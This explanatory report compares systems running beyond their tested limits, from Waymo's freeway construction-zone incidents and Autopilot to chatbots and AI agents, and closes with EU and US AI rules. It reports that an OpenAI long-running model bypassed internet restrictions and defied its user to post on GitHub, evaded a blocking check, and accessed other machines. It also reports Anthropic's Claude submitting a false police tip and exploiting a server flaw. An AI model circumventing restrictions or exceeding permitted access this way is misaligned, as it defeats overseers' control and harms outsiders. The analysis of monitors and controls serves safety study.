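Manufacturers have tried to check that drivers are paying attention, but Autopilot long relied on sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel, which shows only that a hand is on the wheel. In its 2022 review, NHTSA had detailed logs for 43 crashes, and in 37 of them the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash. Some of those drivers may have grabbed the wheel only when they saw the obstacle.

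Warnings can also come too late. The driver at Delray Beach switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash, and the system detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At 69 mph, a car covers nearly 240 metres in that time. An alarm that takes more than 7.7 seconds to sound cannot help with such a crash, even if it is useful on a long drive.

Drivers also tend to pay less attention as the automation improves, which weakens this control further. In a made-up example, an early system needs the driver to intervene once every 100 miles, and an alert driver misses one in 10,000 of those interventions, so there is a crash every million miles. Engineers then improve the software until it needs help only once every 1,000 miles, but the driver, who now rarely has anything to do, misses one intervention in 500. Crashes now happen every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before,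 even though the software needs help a tenth as often. The real numbers could easily come out the other way, but the driver's benefit can't be calculated by assuming that the driver and the software fail independently. The same assumption would overstate the safety of an airliner's two engines.

A camera that watches the driver's eyes checks attention better than a sensor in the steering wheel, and Super Cruise has used one from the start. But a camera can still miss a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else. Driver attention is therefore a reasonable safeguard against occasional faults on roads that suit the system, but a poor substitute for keeping the system on those roads. A person supervising an AI agent through hours of work that nobody has tested it on faces a similar task.

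The risk also falls on people who never agreed to it. Tesla could say that McGee had accepted the terms of use, but Benavides and Angulo, who were standing beside a parked car, had not.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo, which has no human driver to hold responsible, waited longer than it had to before carrying passengers on freeways. In March 2024 a California regulator allowed its cars to drive at up to 65 mph, including on highways, but the company had no immediate plans to do so, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. It began freeway passenger service in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

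A freeway is usually simpler to drive than a city street because it has no pedestrians or junctions, but mistakes there are more serious. A car at 70 mph has nearly eight times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph. Waymo's remote staff can give advice when a car's software can't resolve a situation, but this helps less at freeway speeds. KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) points to the delay in that exchange. If an answer takes two seconds, a car travels 63 metres at 70 mph before receiving it, compared with 22 metres at 25 mph.

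The cars' main difficulty was with roadworks. According to Waymo's account of the first incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes did not recognise a construction zone. At other times it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, and so steered between the cones into a closed lane. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cover the incidents that followed in the autumn.

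| Date in 2026 | Cars entering closed or construction areas | What Waymo or the state did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software, then began to return on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents | Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
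| 9 November | Three more | California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November |

Waymo's June remedy addressed the actual hazard with software that was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned works and gave its remote staff more scope to help. The return to freeways was apparently gradual, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as new at the end of July. By October, however, cars were entering closed lanes again.

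The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two incidents. In one, three robotaxis entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the agency as saying the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action.

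Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026), and the company continued to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

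On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the software fix for this on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a fix for the freeway problems, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, although KJZZ's guest described a fix as already installed.

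A map can keep a car off freeways, but it cannot show every closed lane, because a crew may put out cones in a few minutes at night. Each closure changes the car's operating domain, and the car must detect the change. The National Academies described this difficulty: the detector that should recognise the limit can make mistakes. California has partly addressed the problem for emergencies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that bar driverless cars from entering an area that officials have closed during a public safety incident and require any already inside to leave. Road crews could send similar notices about lane closures, but these would help only if sent before the cones went out.

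### Why a good average does not settle the question

Waymo estimates from its own analysis that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Over 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. In the same analysis, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

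Outside evidence also suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. An insurance institute's study of about 50 million miles found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

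But the averages mostly describe ordinary driving. The human figures in Waymo's analysis exclude freeways, so the 82% is a comparison with people driving on surface streets. Results in the insurance institute's study also varied by location, and CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.

An average crash rate can also obscure a high risk in a small part of the domain. If 1% of Waymo's miles were in conditions where it had five injury crashes per million miles, more than seven times its usual rate, its overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71. The reported reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 81%.

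The lack of injuries in closed lanes is also weak evidence of safety. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. By the same calculation as for the crane in the first section, 11 incidents without a collision cannot exclude a collision risk of nearly one in four per incident. The true risk is probably much lower, since the cars can detect people and brake, but these incidents alone do not show that.

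Because of the ban, some passengers will take a car with a human driver instead, and if Waymo's freeway driving is safer on average, a few more people will be hurt. Stopping all driverless freeway service until someone understood the problem was still the sounder choice, even though a narrower restriction, such as avoiding stretches with planned works, would have kept most of the benefit. Waymo had already tried better information about planned works in June and a further software change on 6 November, and three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. The people most exposed were also road workers on foot, who gain nothing from a passenger's quicker trip.

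Waymo had already limited where its cars could operate in bad weather. According to NHTSA, this was the interim remedy when the company recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because they might drive into standing water. Waymo's record with school buses is a reason for caution about software fixes. The company updated its cars in late 2025 to stop them passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations now under federal review happened after that update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

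The DMV will lift the freeway restriction once Waymo demonstrates that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has not set a numerical threshold, and demonstrating this through normal service would be slow. There were eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November, or about one every four and a half days. To show with 95% confidence that a fix had cut that rate by 90%, the same fleet would have to drive for about 139 days without an incident. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions tests with trained specialists at the wheel. These could be much quicker, because Waymo can deliberately send those cars to lane closures and count how often the specialist has to take over.

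## Chatbots and AI agents that run longer than their safety tests

The evaluated limit of a chatbot includes the length of the conversations in its developer's tests, and a longer conversation takes the chatbot past that limit. An AI agent, a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code or filling in web forms, can likewise run longer than the tasks in its tests. A robotaxi leaves its design domain at a definite place, such as the first cone of a lane closure, but a chatbot or agent can pass its limit while nothing around it changes.

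Longer runs add risk in two ways. The first is that they give an agent more chances to take a harmful action. If an agent takes one in every 10,000 steps on average, the chance of at least one harmful action is 0.2% in a test of 20 steps, 18% in a job of 2,000 steps and 86% in a job of 20,000. A developer could still find this problem with short tests, because 1,000 tests of 20 steps also contain 20,000 steps.

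But a system may also behave worse late in a run than at the start. If an agent looks for a way around a restriction only after 100 failed attempts, 20-step tests will not reveal this behavior, however many are run.

### Microsoft's five-turn limit

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to early users in February 2023, and some long conversations soon went wrong. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's odd behaviour, describes how it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other. According to Search Engine Journal, the chatbot could become repetitive and unhelpful in sessions of 15 or more questions.

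Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation. Clearing it makes sense because a language model writes each reply from the text so far, so one strange reply can lead to another.

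The five-turn cap acted directly on the hazard, was easy to enforce, and left a margin, since the trouble had appeared at three times that length. But the figures Microsoft gave in support showed only that the cap would inconvenience few users. Most found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft gave no failure rates by conversation length, so outsiders could not tell whether five turns was cautious or whether ten would have been as safe. The company soon raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 a day, and expected to relax them further.

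A search engine can work with such a cap because most searches are short. The cap would be useless for an agent built to work for days, and only slightly better for a person who wants to talk through a personal crisis.

### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

People bring crises to chatbots. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules many messages later.

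OpenAI did not cap conversations. It used several other controls, some of which were already in place or in preparation.

| Control | How it deals with length | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to take a break | Encourages shorter sessions | The user can ignore it |
| Moving sensitive conversations to another model | Brings in a model that handles them better | Software must first recognise the conversation as sensitive |
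| Tests made of long conversations | Extends the evaluated envelope | Covers only the kinds of conversation in the tests |
| Safety summaries | Keeps earlier warning signs in view | A summary can be wrong or incomplete |

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced the second of these in September, along with parental controls. The long-conversation tests followed in October. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. The failure rate in ordinary use should therefore be much lower than 5%.

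OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of judgement.

OpenAI introduced the safety summaries in May 2026. They are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, kept for a limited time and used only in serious cases. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. These results are hard to judge without a starting figure, because a 50% improvement could take the share of safe responses from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

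These notes also show a less obvious drawback of Microsoft's approach. Clearing a conversation removes whatever was causing the model's errors, but also any warning signs. If someone mentions suicide in one chat and asks a related question in a new one, the question looks ordinary because the earlier message is gone.

### When instructions arrive in pieces

Chatbots can also do worse at ordinary tasks when a conversation has several turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this by giving models the same tasks in different formats. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of six skills, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran each task ten times in each format on each of 15 models,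 producing more than 200,000 conversations in total.

In one arithmetic problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. He gains only 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. A model that isn't given the melting rate until the next turn may first answer three hours, and that wrong answer is then part of the conversation.

Every model did worse on every task when the instructions came one piece at a time, and scores fell by 39% on average. Models that received all the pieces at once, as a list, kept about 95% of their original score, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

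Most of the loss was in consistency. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A developer who saw a conversation go well once would learn little about how the next attempt would go.

The researchers also tried reminding two OpenAI models of what the user had already said. The table gives the models' average scores on four of the tasks.

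| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces at once, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with one full recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Reminders helped, but neither kind restored the original score. The final recap did better, but in real use nobody knows which turn will be the last. Making the models' output less random did not solve the problem either.

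This is strong evidence that a test with one complete instruction is a poor guide to conversations in which the user explains things gradually, but weaker evidence about the effect of length itself. In a smaller experiment, the researchers split the same tasks into two to eight pieces, and two were enough to make the models unreliable. Microsoft's five-turn cap would not have prevented that. The study also measured whether models completed tasks correctly, not whether they followed safety rules.

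Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They attribute the decline to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. Their method greatly reduced the decline across a range of models. If they are right, better handling of unclear requests may help more than a more capable model. Under either explanation, the user still gets the wrong answer until a developer adds such a fix.

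The newest models Laban and colleagues tested were o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the first half of 2025, so the 39% figure may not apply to current systems. OpenAI's results suggest that newer models hold up better in long conversations about self-harm. But its experience with a model built for much longer work suggests the problem can return when developers again extend how long models run.

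### A model that did not give up

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when staff used the model for other work.

OpenAI had limited the model to internal use and monitored it, but it still behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction on their test environment. This model often kept trying to get around the restriction, and sometimes succeeded.

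In one case, staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its user had told it to post the results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and bypassed the restrictions meant to keep it off the outside internet.

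That took the new model about an hour. Earlier models had faced the same conflict between instructions and given up on posting to GitHub. A test that ended after 20 minutes would have made the new model look as safe as the earlier ones.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it. The harm was slight, but it would have been much worse if the post had contained confidential data, and withdrawing the post would have helped just as little.

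In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, but the model found a way around it. The model described its actions openly in both its messages to the user and its written reasoning.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model. The company did not mention a preset stopping condition, so the decision seems to have depended on people judging the incidents serious enough to justify a pause.

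### Checking the whole sequence

Before letting staff use the model again, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions during long runs, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added trajectory-level monitoring.

Most earlier safeguards judged an agent's actions one at a time, and blocked each one, allowed it or asked the user. That works badly when each action is acceptable but the whole sequence, called a trajectory, is not. For example, an office agent may be allowed to open the customer list, write a summary and email a supplier. If it does all three, the supplier may end up with the customer list.

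OpenAI's new monitor reviews the session as it runs and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Such a monitor would easily catch the model that openly described its workaround, but would have more trouble with one that wrote less about its purpose.

The training addressed a different cause. OpenAI had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them following instructions for longer. An agent that has forgotten the instruction "post only to Slack" can break it without any tendency to defy it. But better memory alone would not stop a model that remembers the instruction and works around it anyway.

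Leaving the decision to the user is a weakness because the user wants the task finished and most alerts may be false. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions contained a serious violation, and the monitor flagged 90% of those sessions and 10% of the rest, it would raise 116 alerts, of which 18 would be real. With about five false alarms for every real one, many users would click "continue" without looking. OpenAI set the first version of the monitor to be cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, which should make users take alerts more seriously but could also let more violations through.

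The monitor may also share weaknesses with the model it watches. If it is a language model, it too must keep track of its instructions while reading a very long record. An airline reduces a similar risk by assigning a different mechanic to each engine.

OpenAI has since taken part of the decision away from the user. Fortune (2026) reported in September that new tools alert the company's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. This is a proper stopping condition because the pause doesn't depend on a busy team taking action. Half an hour is still a long time for software, since an agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take another 180 in that time.

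### How good was the evidence for restarting?

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

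This is some evidence that the changes helped, but it doesn't show how much. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks, the share of unwanted actions that the monitor caught, or the rate of false alarms. If the replay had contained 20 serious violations and the monitor had caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be nearly one in seven, by the calculation used earlier for the crane.

The test was also easier than real use, because OpenAI had built its safeguards in response to these incidents and then tried them on the same tasks. A different kind of failure might look nothing like these incidents. The company also acknowledged that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so a replay without a violation did not necessarily mean that a safeguard had worked.

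OpenAI's rating of some misses as minor is also debatable. In one, the model, for no good reason, logged in to its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. Neither did much damage, partly by luck. A severity rating based on actual damage understates the danger of an action that happened to fail, which is why aviation investigators study near misses.

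The weeks without a serious evasion are some evidence of safety, but how strong it is depends on the amount of use, which OpenAI did not give. It also depends on the monitor, since an evasion the monitor missed might not appear in the record.

OpenAI designed the safeguards, chose the test, graded the misses and decided to restart, and it had a commercial interest in a model that could do this kind of work. That doesn't make its account false, and it published several embarrassing details it could have withheld. But the FAA did not let Boeing alone decide when the 777 was ready to cross oceans, and Davis-Besse shows how much a regulator can miss when it relies on a company's description of its plant.

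### The case for limited use

OpenAI argues in its defence that test conditions never fully match real use, so no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. A developer should therefore start with a small group of users, monitor use closely, stop when something goes wrong, and use what it learns to improve the tests before admitting more users. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which is another reason to monitor real use.

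This is a good argument, and twin-engine airliners came to cross oceans in broadly the same way. The problems were discovered while few people had access, and OpenAI was able to pause the model immediately. If it had released the model to the public based on the old tests, thousands of users could have encountered the same failures without anyone monitoring the model.

Limited use protects outsiders only if the limits hold, and in the GitHub case they did not. Although the trial had few users, the model could still affect people who had never heard of it.

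The argument also does not explain why OpenAI's earlier tests were so much shorter than the work it had built the model to do. The GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation. Longer trials in a better-isolated environment, before staff used the model for real work, would probably have revealed at least its tendency to keep trying. OpenAI could have predicted that a model built for persistence would keep trying when it met an obstacle, even though nobody could have predicted each workaround.

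The airliner programme also measured success at each step, using the engine shutdown rate. OpenAI has published no comparable measure. A similar rule for agents might allow eight-hour tasks only after a given number of four-hour tasks with no serious violation. If the target were at most one serious violation in 1,000 tasks, the required number would be about 3,000, by the rule of thumb from the crane example. That is practical for four-hour tasks run in parallel. For week-long tasks, it would take nearly 60 years of running time, or about two months with 350 copies of the agent running at once.

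That August, OpenAI also halted a major training run and assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company applied the strictest controls to models that might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its policy.

### Anthropic takes its evaluations off the live internet

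OpenAI's main remedy was to monitor the model more closely, while Anthropic responded to a related problem by removing the environments where its models could do harm.

Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. Models had submitted forms they should not have, used a flaw in a university's server, and reached public data without paying the fee.

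According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic called most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task, instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Impossible tasks are a good test of persistence because the only correct response is to give up.

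The best-known case had a different cause, a gap in the model's instructions that a shorter run would not have closed. On 18 July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip falsely claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

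The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police as calling the delay "unacceptable". A monitor that can pause a session does little good if people learn of the problem ten weeks after the session ended.

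Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had previously done so only for some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. It dropped some public evaluations, moved others to offline copies of the web, and restricted the tools that models use to fetch pages. It also began to fix or remove training exercises that rewarded models for bypassing restrictions.

Cutting off the internet is a stronger control than a monitor because it does not depend on recognising a bad action. A model cannot send a false tip to the police from an offline copy of their website. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier detector, a classifier introduced by August that stops a model from trying to escape its test environment or using internet access it was not supposed to have. Its purpose was too narrow to cover many of the October cases, in which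 models misused web access they had been given, so Anthropic had less reason to rely on detection alone.

Anthropic intends to keep the suspension until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch this kind of behaviour. That condition is sensible, but the company has not said what detection rate would count as reliable. Its new measures blocked every reported case when it tested them, but these were the cases that had prompted the measures, as with OpenAI's replay.

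Anthropic's own search for incidents shows why such a result needs caution. Its first review of cybersecurity tests missed a set of records from models with internet access. Anthropic found these records in August, while collecting material to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained another incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. Even a scan that wrongly flagged only one record in 1,000 would leave about 481,000 false alarms to check.

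The suspension also makes Anthropic's safety tests less realistic. Customers use Claude on the live web, where pages fail to load, forms behave unexpectedly and some tasks turn out to be impossible. Offline copies reproduce these conditions imperfectly, so evaluations without internet access may miss the behaviour that led Anthropic to disconnect them. The October report announced no change to web access in the company's products, so until the suspension ends, Anthropic's internal tests will cover less of the real web than its customers' agents do.

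## What AI laws and company policies require beyond the evaluated range

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for themselves when to pause and what would justify a restart. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules that affect such decisions. Some rules require users to stay within a system's stated purpose, and others require developers to retest a system when it or its use changes. Few follow aviation's equivalent-safety test in requiring an extra safeguard as a condition of going beyond those limits.

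### The EU AI Act and the intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and most AI used in medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work.

The limit on use is the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider therefore sets this limit through its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A company whose brochure showed its software being used to read children's scans would struggle to argue that the software was meant only for adults' scans.

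Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it set in advance, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also estimate the risk from reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the clause that requires targeted safeguards refers only to risks from intended use, so it is unclear how much the provider must do about misuse beyond estimating the risk.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. They must also suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think following the instructions may create a serious risk.

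That duty to suspend does not mention use against the instructions, presumably because the Act already forbids it. A deployer cannot make such use permissible by adding its own safeguards. The prohibition resembles OSHA's flat ban on overloading construction cranes and is also easy to check.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For deployers, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, according to *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

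### When a user becomes the provider

A deployer that changes a system enough takes over the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

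A bank that turns a general chatbot into a tool for scoring loan applicants would fall under the third. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its assessed purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing the expected changes in the first one.

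The list leaves a gap when an employer takes a high-risk tool meant for ranking graduate applicants and uses it, unaltered, to choose senior managers. The second route does not apply because the system has not changed, and the third does not apply because the tool was already high-risk. The employer would break the instructions but would not clearly become responsible for a new assessment.

The July amendments help a deployer that becomes a provider. The original provider must now share technical documents, known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. With this information, the new provider can see where the existing evidence ends. But the original provider is exempt from these duties if it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

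Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can allow some high-risk systems into use before their assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life. The permission is temporary and delays only the assessment, since the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's safety requirements. The British military's Clearance with Limited Evidence is more explicit about missing evidence, because it requires engineers to find it by a deadline.

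### The EU code for general-purpose models

People use the models behind ChatGPT and Claude for almost anything, so a narrow intended purpose makes little sense for them. The EU AI Act has separate rules for these general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the code but Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

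The code's safety chapter covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Developers who sign it agree to run quick evaluations at trigger points they choose in advance, based on time, training compute, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while working), the number of users, or the tools the model can use. They also agree to do a full risk assessment before release and to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

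That judgement must include a safety margin. The code gives three reasons: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may not have brought out its full abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. The code requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk and sets no figure for it, whereas engineers can express a crane's margin as a percentage of its rated load.

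Developers must also write down the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for release would no longer hold. If one of these occurs, or if the model gets new tools, more inference compute or a materially different use, they must update their report to the Commission's AI Office. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers.

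Suppose a developer assessed an agent on two-hour tasks and now wants to sell 48-hour runs. Each run uses perhaps 24 times as much inference compute, so the developer should reassess the agent first. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the agent, or add safeguards and assess it again. The code therefore requires compensating controls here but lets the developer choose them. It is stricter on computer security, where a developer that skips a listed measure must find another that achieves the same objective.

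Developers set their own level of acceptable risk, which is a weakness. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must at least define the criteria in advance. The full assessment is also tied to placing a model on the market, so a model that a company uses only internally, like OpenAI's long-running one, might get just the quick checks.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced. Later that month it sent developers its first formal requests for information, which covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It did not name the companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission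 can evaluate a model itself.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more exact method for planned changes. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can ask it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing each one, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

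For example, the manufacturer of software that finds tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images. If a version found only 93%, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

The FDA decides on the plan once, and the manufacturer then applies it to each update. This works like a stopping condition because the manufacturer sets the pass mark before spending money on a particular version. The manufacturer must run the tests, and the FDA may also require, for example, new labels or notice if the device does not work as intended. But the plan covers only foreseen changes, and it does not bind a doctor who uses the device in a new way.

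### Waivers in US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' use of AI. Under the memorandum, a system is "high-impact" if its output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies that use high-impact systems must follow minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using systems that did not meet these requirements.

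An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, why following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must then track the waiver, review it each year, report it to the budget office and publish a summary.

These conditions resemble those for a British Operational Emergency Clearance, which also requires a named official, a stated reason and a yearly review. But the memorandum does not require the agency to replace the waived practice with another safeguard. An agency could waive testing before use because of an emergency, then run the system for a year without monitoring it more closely. The agency also need not apply the full list of practices to small, time-limited pilots that the chief AI officer certifies,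 although it should follow the practices where it can.

### Three state laws

Three US states regulate the largest AI developers, mostly by making them publish their plans and report accidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover risks from models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, they must publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and a summary of the risk assessment.

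California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's promises some legal force. But the company may weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

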